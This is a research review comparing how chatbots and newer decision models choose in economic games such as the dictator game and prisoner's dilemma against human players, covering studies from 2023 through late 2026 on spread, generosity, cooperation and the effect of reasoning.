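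An informed judge can be extremely accurate when it has more than one number to go on. In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) built three such judges for written answers. They retrained a chatbot on people's answers, then scored each text by how much more likely the retrained version was than the original to produce it. All three judges scored the human answer higher in essentially every pair of one human answer and one from the original chatbot. Judges of written answers can use every word as evidence, whereas a gift of $50 is a single piece of evidence that fits many people.

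### What "statistically indistinguishable" means

Mei and colleagues wrote that GPT-4 was statistically indistinguishable from a random human, but they did find a difference, since GPT-4 won or tied significantly more often than a random person did. They showed that a judge who sees one choice from each player, and knows only how common each choice is among people, would on average take GPT-4 for the human at least as often as a real person.

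Jones and Bergen faced a similar puzzle when judges mistook GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of the conversations where it was instructed to play a particular character. They argued that doing better than people doesn't count as failing to be indistinguishable from them, because some real people also seem more human than others. The same argument applies to a single choice in a game. A person who offers half as proposer would also win or tie every draw, and nobody would conclude that this person isn't human.

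The behavioural Turing test doesn't work for a set of choices. Five randomly chosen people would all give $50 only about once in 2,700 times, but GPT-4 gave $50 in each of five sessions. "Indistinguishable from a random human" is therefore a claim about one choice from one player, and gives no reason to expect a thousand GPT-4 sessions to resemble a thousand people.

A high score isn't evidence of generosity. To get the best possible score against these players, a model would have to offer half as proposer, defect in the prisoner's dilemma and, almost certainly, keep all the money as dictator, so GPT-4 would have passed more easily if it had been more selfish.

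## Later chatbots against the same players

GPT-4's even splits and frequent cooperation might have been specific to OpenAI's models of early 2023. Researchers have since given the same games to newer models from several companies and compared their answers with those of the same MobLab players. The larger chatbots still vary much less than people. Most also give away more than people do in the dictator game, but the results in other games are mixed. The newest comparison doesn't include how much the models gave.

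### Five companies in 2024

Xie and colleagues tested 17 versions of chatbots from OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Mistral, as they stood at the end of July 2024. They reused the 2023 prompts for all six games and collected 50 valid answers per game from each version. Their main results cover one flagship model per company:

| Player | First-round cooperation | Average dictator's gift | Wins | Losses | Distance from people |
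|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | $50 | 40.6% | 37.2% | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 100% | $50 | 46.4% | 24.1% | 22.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60% | $53–54 | 29.9% | 52.9% | 22.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | $47–48 | 36.3% | 43.5% | 20.7 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 100% | $50 | 41.6% | 36.0% | 20.5 |
| People | 45.1% | $26 | 39.5% | 39.5% | 0 |

The wins and losses come from the behavioural Turing test, and the distances are Wasserstein distances averaged over the games. The paper doesn't state average gifts, but they follow from the errors it reports for the utility formula. If *g* is the share given away, the dictator's error is the average of *g*² for a purely selfish player and the average of (1 − *g*)² for a purely selfless one. Subtracting the second from the first leaves 2*g* − 1 on average, so

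average gift = (1 + selfish error − selfless error) / 2.

For people this gives (1 + 0.11 − 0.60) / 2 = 0.255, or about $26, which matches the known average.

All five flagships gave away nearly twice as much as people did, and all five cooperated more often in the first round of the prisoner's dilemma. But as investors in the trust game, the models mostly sent about $50, only a little more than the human average. Most put $10 of their $20 into the public goods pot, which is also close to what people do.

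Gemini 1.5 Pro seems to have contributed less to the pot than people did. The own-payoff weight that best fits its contributions is 0.606, compared with 0.526 for people. Under the fitted model, a weight of 0.606 corresponds to an average contribution of about $6.40, while people put in about $9.

The same model often offered $90 to $99 as proposer in the ultimatum game. Xie and colleagues interpret this as a strong tendency towards altruism, but that is hard to reconcile with the dictator game, where the model gave little more than half. The risk of rejection doesn't explain the offers well either, since more than nine in ten people would accept $50. The model would produce the same numbers if it misread the question as asking how much it would keep, and the study doesn't test for that.

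The flagship models also differed in how much risk they took. GPT-4o opened only 14 boxes on average in the bomb risk game, although GPT-4 had opened 58 a year earlier. Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2 opened 50 nearly every time.

### Closer to each other than to people

Some of the chatbots were much closer to each other than any of them was to the human players. The distance between Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2 was 4.5, about a fifth of either model's distance from the human players. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the exception, with distances of 19.6 to 23.3 from the other four flagship models, roughly the same as its distance from the human players.

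The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 was the closest to people, at 17.2, which Xie and colleagues attribute to its relatively varied choices. OpenAI's later versions moved away from the human distribution. Between June 2023 and January 2024, GPT-3.5 went from 17.2 to 19.0 and GPT-4 from 20.4 to 25.5. The newer GPT-4 made less varied choices than the older one in every game except bomb risk.

However, variety alone doesn't make a model resemble people. Xie and colleagues list Claude 3 Sonnet among the smaller models whose choices varied more than those of their larger counterparts, but its choices didn't vary in the same places as people's, and at 27.4 it was the furthest from people of all 17 versions.

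Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost more draws than it won in the behavioural Turing test, and Gemini 1.5 Pro lost more than half, well short of the human benchmark. The paper's claim that all the tested chatbots showed a remarkable ability to pass the test therefore overstates how well these two did.

### Smaller models and a fresh GPT-4o in 2025

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, ran the dictator, ultimatum, public goods and bomb risk games on four models and compared the results with the 2023 study's human data. They collected 100 valid answers per role from a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, from DeepSeek's V3, and from two much smaller models, Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

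In the dictator game, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen gave significantly more than people did, but Llama did not. In the public goods game, DeepSeek contributed more than people and Qwen contributed less. Only Qwen offered significantly more than people did as proposer. The same model could therefore look more generous than people in one game and less generous in another.

The spread differed enormously between models. Wang and colleagues divided each standard deviation by the width of the answer range and averaged over the five roles:

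| Player | Average standard deviation, as a share of the range | Relative to people |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.030 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 0.054 | 23% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.110 | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.218 | 94% |
| People | 0.231 | 100% |

Llama 3.1 8B is the clearest exception to the claim that chatbots vary less than people. But it failed the behavioural Turing test in two of the five roles, more than any other model, so it often spread its choices over amounts that few people pick. Temperature doesn't explain why Llama varied more than GPT-4o, because each model ran at its default, which was 0.6 for Llama and 1 for GPT-4o.

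Wang and colleagues then replaced the open question with a list of 21 amounts to choose from. This significantly changed the average choice in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and role. People's choices may also depend on the format, but comparisons between people and models are less reliable when the questions they were given differ more.

### Ten ways of asking for a split

A single prompt can make a model look more consistent than it is. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) wrote ten neutral versions of the dictator game's instructions and gave each version to eight models ten times. They also varied the sum, the currency and the background instruction, one at a time. They compared the results with a published average across many dictator game experiments, in which people gave away about 28%, rather than with the MobLab players.

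Most models split the money evenly under most conditions. When they didn't, they usually gave away more than half, and Grok 3 Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 70B frequently gave away most of the money. Qwen2.5 7B, which also gave too little to the public goods pot, kept more for itself more often than the others did. Together with the earlier result, this suggests that Qwen is fairly selfish for a chatbot in the dictator game but still generous by human standards.

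Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3 stayed close to an even split when the wording, sum or currency changed. Gemini's choices shifted a great deal. It gave away a larger share of larger sums, the reverse of what people do, and was far more generous when the currency was written as "BTC" than as "Bitcoin". Gemini could therefore look mildly or extravagantly generous depending on the prompt.

Each model answered in free text and then converted its own reply into numbers. Any error in that conversion went into the results.

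*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) compared twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with published human results and found an even stronger effect of presentation. Swapping the order of the two actions in the instructions cut one model's cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by 58 percentage points.

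It also suggests that first-round comparisons overstate how closely the models resemble people. In a ten-round public goods game, eight of eleven models started with contributions close enough to people's to count as equivalent, but none matched people's contributions by the end. People typically start by giving around half their money and give less in later rounds, so a first-round match is weak evidence that a model cooperates as people do.

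### GPT-4.1 against individual players

Jackson and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025, the instructions for ten game roles without assigning it any character. In each role, its choices generally fell on one or two points in the range of possible choices, while people's choices covered much of that range.

They then compared these default choices with those of 1,734 people who had each played at least five of the roles. For the median person, GPT-4.1's choices were off by an average of 29% of the answer range. The average difference was within 10% for only 30 people (1.7%). If GPT-4.1 played like a typical person, its choices would probably be close to those of many more people. A fixed set of popular choices can score well on each game separately even if almost nobody makes that combination of choices across five games.

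### Cooperation splits by company

By early 2026, the claim that chatbots cooperate more than people no longer held for chatbots in general. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Overall cooperation ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. For comparison, Affonso cites an average of about 37% across human experiments with a single-round prisoner's dilemma.

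The companies moved in opposite directions:

| Model family | Cooperation, from older to newer models |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's small models | GPT-4o Mini 50.3%, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5%, GPT-4.1 Nano 15.1%, GPT-5 Mini 6.3%, GPT-5 Nano 1.5% |
| Google's Flash models | Gemini 2.0 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 28.5%, Gemini 3 56.8% |

OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, so cooperation didn't collapse in all of OpenAI's models. Four of Anthropic's larger models cooperated between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time, and Anthropic's two small Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time.

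These figures depend on the opponents. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played each other as well as fixed strategies such as tit for tat. Nine of the most capable models at the time played only fixed strategies, once per pairing. A model that repays cooperation with cooperation will cooperate more when its opponents do, so part of the gap between Anthropic's small and large models may come from this difference in design. The trends in the table are more reliable because the models within each row were tested the same way.

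The human benchmark is also an imperfect comparison, because the models usually played ten rounds, in which early cooperation may be strategic, while the 37% comes from single-round games. The last round is a fairer comparison. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 still cooperated in about 57% of last rounds, while people typically do so in 10% to 20%. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of the games through the ninth round, then defected in every last round. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round.

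By this measure, the newer Claude models are much more cooperative than people, Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation looks calculated, and GPT-5 Nano is less cooperative than any of the human groups that Affonso cites. A general claim about "chatbots" describes only their average difference from people, which is smaller than the differences among the chatbots themselves.

### The models of late 2026

In November 2026, Saxena and colleagues compared eight later language models with the same MobLab players: GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI, Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemma 4 from Google, Claude Haiku 5.5 from Anthropic, GLM-5.3 Flash from the Chinese company Z.AI, and the small Qwen3.5 4B from Alibaba. They ran Gemini Flash and Qwen at two levels of reasoning, which gave ten sets of results.

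Saxena and colleagues also tested ten decision models, a new kind of model that writes no text. A decision model reads a situation, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option. Asked once how much to give in a dictator game, it might put 35% on one amount and 20% on another, so a single reply gives a distribution. Saxena and colleagues call four of the models, Jev, Perplexity, Mammoth and D1 Ultra, "frontier" models because they scored highest on a general test of decision-making.

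The paper compares every language model with each frontier decision model, and compares the decision models with a player who picks each of the ten answer bins with equal probability. Together, these comparisons show how the language models did against random choice. Perplexity was closer to people than the random player was by 2.4% of the answer range, and GPT-6 Sol was further from people than Perplexity was by 18.9% of the range. Sol was therefore 16.5 points (18.9 − 2.4) further from people than the random player. The comparisons with Jev give the same result, because Jev was 7.2 points further from people than the random player and Sol was 9.3 points further than Jev.

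The same subtraction works for the win rates. The table gives both results, averaged over seven roles:

| Model | Extra distance from people, compared with random choice (points) | Extra win rate, compared with random choice (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | +17.5 | +27.3 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, no reasoning | +17.0 | +14.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | +16.5 | +26.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +15.5 | +26.3 |
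| Gemini 4 Argon | +14.7 | +23.3 |
| Gemma 4 | +13.3 | +30.2 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | +12.6 | +26.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +10.2 | +27.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +9.8 | +27.9 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, with reasoning | +8.1 | +33.4 |
| Jev (decision model) | +7.2 | +5.3 |
| D1 Ultra (decision model) | −1.3 | +6.3 |
| Mammoth (decision model) | −1.3 | +5.4 |
| Perplexity (decision model) | −2.4 | +4.3 |

Every language model won far more often than the random player, but its choices were further from the human distribution than the random player's were. The models identified the popular choices but made them more often than people did.

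Random choice is a hard benchmark to beat on distance from human choices, especially for investors in the trust game. Choices spread evenly from $0 to $100 have a standard deviation of about $29, and people's choices vary even more, with a standard deviation of $36. A model that nearly always sends the same amount therefore cannot closely match them.

Small samples explain only a little of the models' distance from people. Fifty people drawn at random would also differ somewhat from the full population. *BehaviorBench* (2026), which also scores models by their distance from people in economic games, estimates this kind of error by repeatedly redrawing the human answers. With 50 answers, the expected error is about 4% of the range if people's choices are spread evenly. The smallest gap between a language model and random choice was twice that.

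Saxena and colleagues don't report average gifts, offers or contributions. Their distance score measures how far a model's choices are from people's but not in which direction, so a model that gave far more than people could get the same score as one that gave far less. Their results are strong evidence that late-2026 chatbots vary less than people in these games, but no evidence either way about whether they are more generous.

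### How much decision models recover

The four frontier decision models were closer to people than the language models in 79 of 80 comparisons, each by a statistically significant margin, and the remaining comparison showed no clear difference. The language models, however, had significantly higher win rates in every case. The decision models thus recovered more of the human spread but matched the typical choice less well.

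The amount they recovered is less impressive when compared with random choice. Perplexity, the best of them, was only 2.4 points closer to people than the random player was, and Jev was further away. Saxena and colleagues also presented the bins as an ordered scale instead of a list of separate options. This raised all four win rates to between 7.5 and 9.0 points above random choice, but left only Perplexity and Mammoth closer to people than the random player was, by about one point each. Much of the decision models' advantage over language models in these games may come from hedging across the options, although their higher win rates show that they aren't just guessing.

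The two kinds of model also answered slightly different questions. The decision models chose among ten listed options, while the language models could give any number. Wang and colleagues found that listing options often changes a model's choices, so this difference in format could account for part of the gap.

It probably doesn't account for all of it. Saxena and colleagues also used a survey that asks American households what they would do if their income rose or fell by 10%. Both kinds of model received descriptions of 1,000 real respondents and chose from the same seven answers. Every frontier decision model was again closer to the human distribution than every language model, but two language models, Gemini 4 Argon and GLM-5.3 Flash, came fairly close behind and did better than random choice. Language models' answers therefore aren't always very narrow, at least when the prompts describe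 different people.

A third test used choices between two jobs at different wages. As the wage gap widened, people's choices shifted gradually from one job to the other, and so did those of the frontier decision models. The language models tended to switch all at once, because at a given wage each model chose the same job nearly every time.

### The gaps in the record

None of these studies covers OpenAI's or Anthropic's strongest models of late 2026. The newest comparison includes only one Anthropic model, the small Haiku. For Gemini 4 Argon and the GPT-6 models that Saxena and colleagues tested, the spread is known, but not the average gift or how often they would cooperate with a MobLab player in the prisoner's dilemma. Results for older models are a poor basis for guessing, because cooperation changed so much between one generation and the next.

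| Models | Human comparison | Direction of the gap | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, early 2023 (Mei and colleagues) | MobLab | More generous as dictator and banker, more cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma; close to people as investor and in public goods | Narrower, especially GPT-4 |
| Five flagships, mid-2024 (Xie and colleagues) | MobLab | More generous as dictator, more cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma; Gemini 1.5 Pro probably gave less in public goods | Narrower |
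| GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, tested 2025 (Wang and colleagues) | MobLab | Three of four more generous as dictator; Qwen gave less in public goods | 13% to 94% of the human standard deviation |
| Eight models, tested 2025 (Einwiller and colleagues) | Published average | Mostly even splits or more, above the human 28% | From almost none to wide, across different wordings |
| GPT-4.1 (Jackson and colleagues) | MobLab | Average choices not reported | One or two points in most roles |
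| 25 models up to early 2026 (Affonso) | Published averages | Cooperation from 1.5% to 71.5%, on both sides of the human 37% | Not compared with people |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Haiku 5.5 and others, late 2026 (Saxena and colleagues) | MobLab | Not reported | 8 to 18 points further from people than random choice |
| Strongest OpenAI and Anthropic models, late 2026 | None | Untested | Untested |

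## Models that reason before they choose

GPT-4 cooperated in 91.7% of its first-round choices in the prisoner's dilemma. Li and Shirado (2025) found in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* that OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, cooperated in only 16 of 100 single-round games. o1 is a reasoning model, meaning OpenAI trained it to write out a chain of thought before it answers. Anthropic and Google have since built the same ability into their chatbots. If reasoning makes a model less cooperative, the results from 2023 may not apply to current models.

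### Four pairs of models

Li and Shirado compared four models that answer directly with four closely related models that reason first, and ran each model 100 times in each game. The instructions gave the payoffs but set no goal, and described everything else, including any future interaction, as uncertain.

In their prisoner's dilemma, each player keeps 100 points or gives them to a partner, who receives double. In their public goods game, each of four players keeps 100 points or puts them all into a pot, which the experimenters double and divide equally. As on MobLab, contributors get back half of what they put in, but here they can't contribute only some of their points.

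| Player | Dictator's gift, of 100 | Cooperation, prisoner's dilemma | Contribution, public goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.6 | 95% | 96% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42.0 | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.3 | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 29.7 | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.8 | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 27.6 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 | 100% | 99% |
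| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 32.1 | 96% | 93% |
| People, published averages | about 28 | about 37% | 37.7% of their money |

Li and Shirado tested no people, so the human averages come from other experiments with similar games, and Affonso cites the last two. Compared with these averages, o1, Gemini Thinking and R1 cooperated less in both group dilemmas, while GPT-4o, Gemini Flash and both versions of Claude cooperated far more.

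In the dictator game, reasoning lowered the average gift in every pair of models, but all four reasoning models still gave about as much as people do, or more. o1 gave nothing in 16% of its games and still averaged 42 points. Two of the reasoning models also varied more in their gifts than their non-reasoning counterparts. The standard deviation was 18 points for o1 and 19 for Gemini Thinking, compared with 4 for GPT-4o and 22 for the MobLab players.

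Claude provides the best test of reasoning's effect because Li and Shirado used the same model with extended thinking off and on. GPT-4o and o1 may also differ in other ways, such as their training data. Turning on Claude's reasoning lowered its cooperation by only 4 points in the prisoner's dilemma and 6 in the public goods game. The large drops all came from pairs of separately released models. DeepSeek-V3 also fits the theory poorly, since it hardly ever cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without reasoning.

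### Adding steps to one model

Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o write a set number of reasoning steps before choosing in the public goods game. Cooperation fell from 96% with no added steps to 33% with fifteen, and most of the drop came within the first five or six. In a separate test, they told the model to reflect on its first answer, consider the outcomes and answer again. That cut cooperation by 57.7%, to roughly 40%.

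This is better evidence that reasoning matters, because the model stays the same. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial the fifth step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", a goal that the instructions never mentioned. A chatbot may also take the request to reflect as a hint that its first answer was wrong.

### Mixed groups

In the repeated version, groups of four played ten rounds without knowing how many there would be. Li and Shirado tried every mix of GPT-4o and o1, with 100 runs of each. All-GPT-4o groups kept cooperating at a very high rate, while all-o1 groups cooperated about 20% of the time. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o started at 95% cooperation and o1 at 20%. GPT-4o then cooperated less and o1 more, and the group settled below 50%. Within a mixed group, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, but groups with more o1 players earned less overall.

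The all-GPT-4o groups earned an average of 3,932 points and the all-o1 groups 740, which is 81% less. These totals appear to count only the points that cooperation added. Each contribution of 100 points creates another 100, so four players could add at most 4,000 points in ten rounds. If the 4,000 points the players received to begin with are included, the o1 groups ended up with about 40% less than the GPT-4o groups.

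### A game with rewards and punishments

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave models a harder public goods game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. Each round, every player first joined one of two groups, then decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute to that group's pot. The software multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members. In one group, members could then spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent either gave the target one token or took away three.

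If all seven players join the same group, a player gets back only about 0.23 tokens (1.6 / 7) for each token they contribute. Free-riding is therefore tempting unless the others will punish it or reward contributions.

| Player | Average contribution, of 20 | Share contributing 5 or less | Share choosing the group with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 58.9% |
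| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 97.5% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 29.5% | 70.5% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7.2% | 42.9% |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 51.4% | 47.6% |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 69.3% | 28.0% |
| People | 18.3 | near 0% by the end | 92.9% by the end |

The human figures come from an experiment that Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach published in 2006. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues copied its design but recruited no human players. Every reasoning model contributed less than every model without reasoning, and much less than people. Three of the four models without reasoning also contributed much less than people, so this game offers little support for the claim that chatbots are more cooperative than people, even if reasoning models are left out.

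People gave 1.66 punishments for every reward, while all the models rewarded more often than they punished.

The results for the three versions of o3-mini don't fit the paper's title very well. Average contributions rose with the amount of reasoning, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens. The high setting, like o1-preview, had only one run, in which players swung between cooperating and defecting, so the increase could be chance. Still, Li and Shirado found the opposite when they added reasoning steps to GPT-4o.

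### Why a payoff calculation might lead to selfish choices

The usual explanation is that writing out the payoffs shows that cooperating earns a player less. In Li and Shirado's public goods game, for example, a player always earns 50 points more by keeping the 100 points than by contributing them. A model that answers immediately may skip this calculation and give the answer that sounds cooperative.

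The written explanations in the 15-round game fit this account. o1-mini's explanation for contributing nothing was that this maximised its own payoff. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the explanations by type, and appeals to the selfish equilibrium were 32 percentage points more common among players whose cooperation collapsed than among cooperative players. However, a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice. All the models in this game, including the cooperative ones, had to justify their decisions, so putting reasons into words can't be enough to make a model selfish.

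Arithmetic alone can't explain the choice either, because it shows which option earns more but not why a player would prefer to earn more. DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in Li and Shirado's two group dilemmas, but its choices in other games show that it didn't care only about its own points. It gave away 28% of its points as dictator, and in every trial it gave up 6 points to remove 30 from a player who had taken points from somebody else.

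Some of the cooperation that reasoning removes may have been a mistake. Llama 3.3 70B justified contributing all 20 tokens partly by saying this would raise its own payoff, but each token it contributed returned only about a quarter of its value. Contributing could raise its payoff only if it brought rewards or encouraged the others to give more. A model that drops this argument after calculating the return has corrected its arithmetic and hasn't necessarily become less generous.

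Li and Shirado suggest a possible deeper cause, which they didn't test. Post-training rewards chatbots for answers people find considerate, which could produce generous first responses, while developers of reasoning methods drew partly on work on poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to restore cooperation between models, describes a simpler pressure. Programs that learn independently to maximise their own reward in single-round dilemmas tend to end up defecting.

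### The human studies behind the idea

Li and Shirado took their title from a 2012 paper in *Nature* by Rand, Greene and Nowak, who argued that people cooperate by intuition and become selfish when they stop to think. In that paper, players in a four-person public goods game gave more when they had to decide quickly than when they had to wait.

The finding has not replicated well. *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?* (Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester, 2014) used the same kind of game and didn't find the effect in its first experiment. *Registered replication report* (Bouwmeester and colleagues, 2017) combined 21 replications with methods fixed in advance. FORRT's online record of replications, under the entry *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*, lists these two attempts and a third, all marked as failed.

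Some evidence points the other way. *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas* (2014) reports that rushed players contributed more even when the instructions presented the game as a competition. But Capraro and Cococcioni (2016), in *Rethinking spontaneous giving*, pointed out that players in earlier studies had unlimited time to read the instructions before the clock started. When the researchers applied the time limit to the instructions, cooperation in a single-round prisoner's dilemma fell.

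Li and Shirado measured the models directly, so these failures don't weaken their results for models. But the failures make it doubtful that reasoning models are reproducing a human habit, because people may not have that habit.

This research's distinction between "pure" and strategic cooperation is useful for models. *A quantitative description of the transition between intuitive altruism and rational deliberation* (2019) cites an analysis of many experiments in which deliberation reduced pure cooperation, which brings the player no benefit, but not strategic cooperation, which can benefit the player later.

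### Newer models in repeated games

In repeated games, where cooperation can pay, the 2026 results mostly show no drop. Affonso's 25 models included three pairs with and without reasoning, tested across ten cooperation games:

| Pair | Cooperation without reasoning | Cooperation with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% | 26.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 31.0% | 36.6% |

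The first two differences are too small to distinguish from chance, and the third is in the opposite direction. Li and Shirado saw contributions from this same DeepSeek pair fall from 23% to zero. The comparison may understate the effect of reasoning, though, because the standard versions also wrote some text while deciding.

de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, had models play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. Among the older models, Claude 3.5 cooperated 56.8% of the time and GPT-4o 42.9%. The newer reasoning models were within or close to that range: 56.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 54.4% for GPT-5.2 and 52.3% for Gemini 3. As de Melo and colleagues acknowledge, the two generations differ in much more than reasoning.

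The reasoning models' average cooperation rates obscure large differences between partners. The models cooperated 91.2% of the time with partners who rewarded cooperation and forgave some defections, but 17.7% with partners who exploited them. In the last round against a generous partner, Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation. GPT-5.2's earlier cooperation therefore looks strategic, while Claude's cooperation is harder to explain as self-interest.

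de Melo and colleagues also changed the payoffs so that cooperating always earned the player more. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time in this game, which cost them and their partners points. The reasoning models cooperated every time. Reasoning thus seems to tie cooperation more closely to what it pays, which can raise it as well as lower it.

### Whether repeated play looks human

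In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) tested whether models, like people, cooperate more with a partner they will meet again. They used human data from an earlier 100-round experiment, in which people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when the partner kept changing.

Five small open-weight models didn't show this pattern. Qwen2.5 7B cooperated in every round under both conditions. Gemma 7B's cooperation rate dropped only from 93% to 88% when partners changed, and Falcon 7B's stayed above 87% in both conditions. Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-mini cooperated more with changing partners than with a fixed one. Phi-mini's rate rose from 28% to 50%, almost the reverse of the human figures.

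These models couldn't reason in writing, because the prompt demanded a single letter. It also told them to choose only to maximise their own points, so the constant cooperation is hard to read as concern for the other player. Cooperating earned Qwen 300 points in each condition, while people averaged 212 with a fixed partner and 157 with changing ones. A model that always cooperates does well with a copy of itself, which never tests that cooperation by defecting. Gao and Raffo also ran each condition only once per model and gave the "changing" partner no memory instead of rotating partners, so the exact percentages are uncertain. It is clearer that the models didn't respond to the partner as people do, since none of the five came close to the human drop of 28 points.

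Earlier chatbots also adapted poorly. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots from late 2023 with 82 people in trust games of up to six rounds. The chatbots' first investments in single-round games resembled people's, but the chatbots' responses to the other player's moves looked mostly random.

Cooperation can also fall sharply when models don't write out their reasoning. In one such set of results from *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 87% of the time with no history of past play and 25% with the longest history, while Gemma 3 12B stayed at essentially 100% throughout.

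The large reasoning models respond to their partners, but their play still differs from people's. In de Melo and colleagues' analysis, once other factors were set aside, the partner's strategy accounted for about 18% of the variation in people's cooperation and 95% of the variation in Claude Sonnet 4.6's. People facing the same partner differ from one another, whereas repeated runs of one model differ very little, so the partner accounts for nearly all the variation left in the model's play. The percentages therefore don't mean that Claude reacted five times as strongly as people did.

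### When there is no next round

The strongest evidence against the general claim that chatbots are prosocial comes from one-round games, where cooperating can't bring any later reward. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine models a one-round prisoner's dilemma. GPT-4o chose more or less at random. The other eight, all newer, defected essentially every time. They included Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.20 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. People cooperate in about 37% of such games.

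Six of the eight models always cooperated once the prompt gave a high enough score for how similar the other player was to them. The score needed ranged from 60% to 80%, depending on the model. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated at most 70% of the time. Selfishness could also explain this cooperation. Some models treated the score as the probability *p* that the other player would make the same choice, and usually assumed that the other would otherwise defect. With Li and Shirado's payoffs, cooperating would then earn 200*p* points on average and defecting 100, so a selfish player who reasons this way should cooperate when *p* is above one half. In their written reasoning, the models mostly cited their own payoff and rarely the total for both players.

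In Affonso's study, which included two of these models, Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 56.8% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 40%, mostly in repeated games, but neither cooperated when there was only one round and no mention of similarity. The same chatbot could therefore appear more or less cooperative than people, depending on the number of rounds.

Only some models are therefore more prosocial than people, and only in some games. This is most reliably true in the dictator game, where even o1 gave away more than people do. Reasoning also reveals the least in that game, because a gift obviously costs the giver money.

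## Comparisons with people other than students

Most people compared with chatbots so far, including Mei and colleagues' classroom players, are students. GPT-4's even split may look generous partly because students give away less than other adults. Researchers can check this by comparing chatbots with a broader group of people, or by measuring how much students differ from everyone else in the same games.

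### Four chatbots and a representative sample

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared chatbots with 285 people from a representative US sample on 22 written dilemmas. The chatbots were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). Nine of the dilemmas were collective action problems, in which a person's own interest conflicts with the group's, such as whether to save water during a drought. The other 13 set costs and benefits against a moral rule, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide.

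The models gave more altruistic answers than people did to the collective action problems. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports the results for these questions about helping others, such as one about a job that you hate but that helps a lot of people. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

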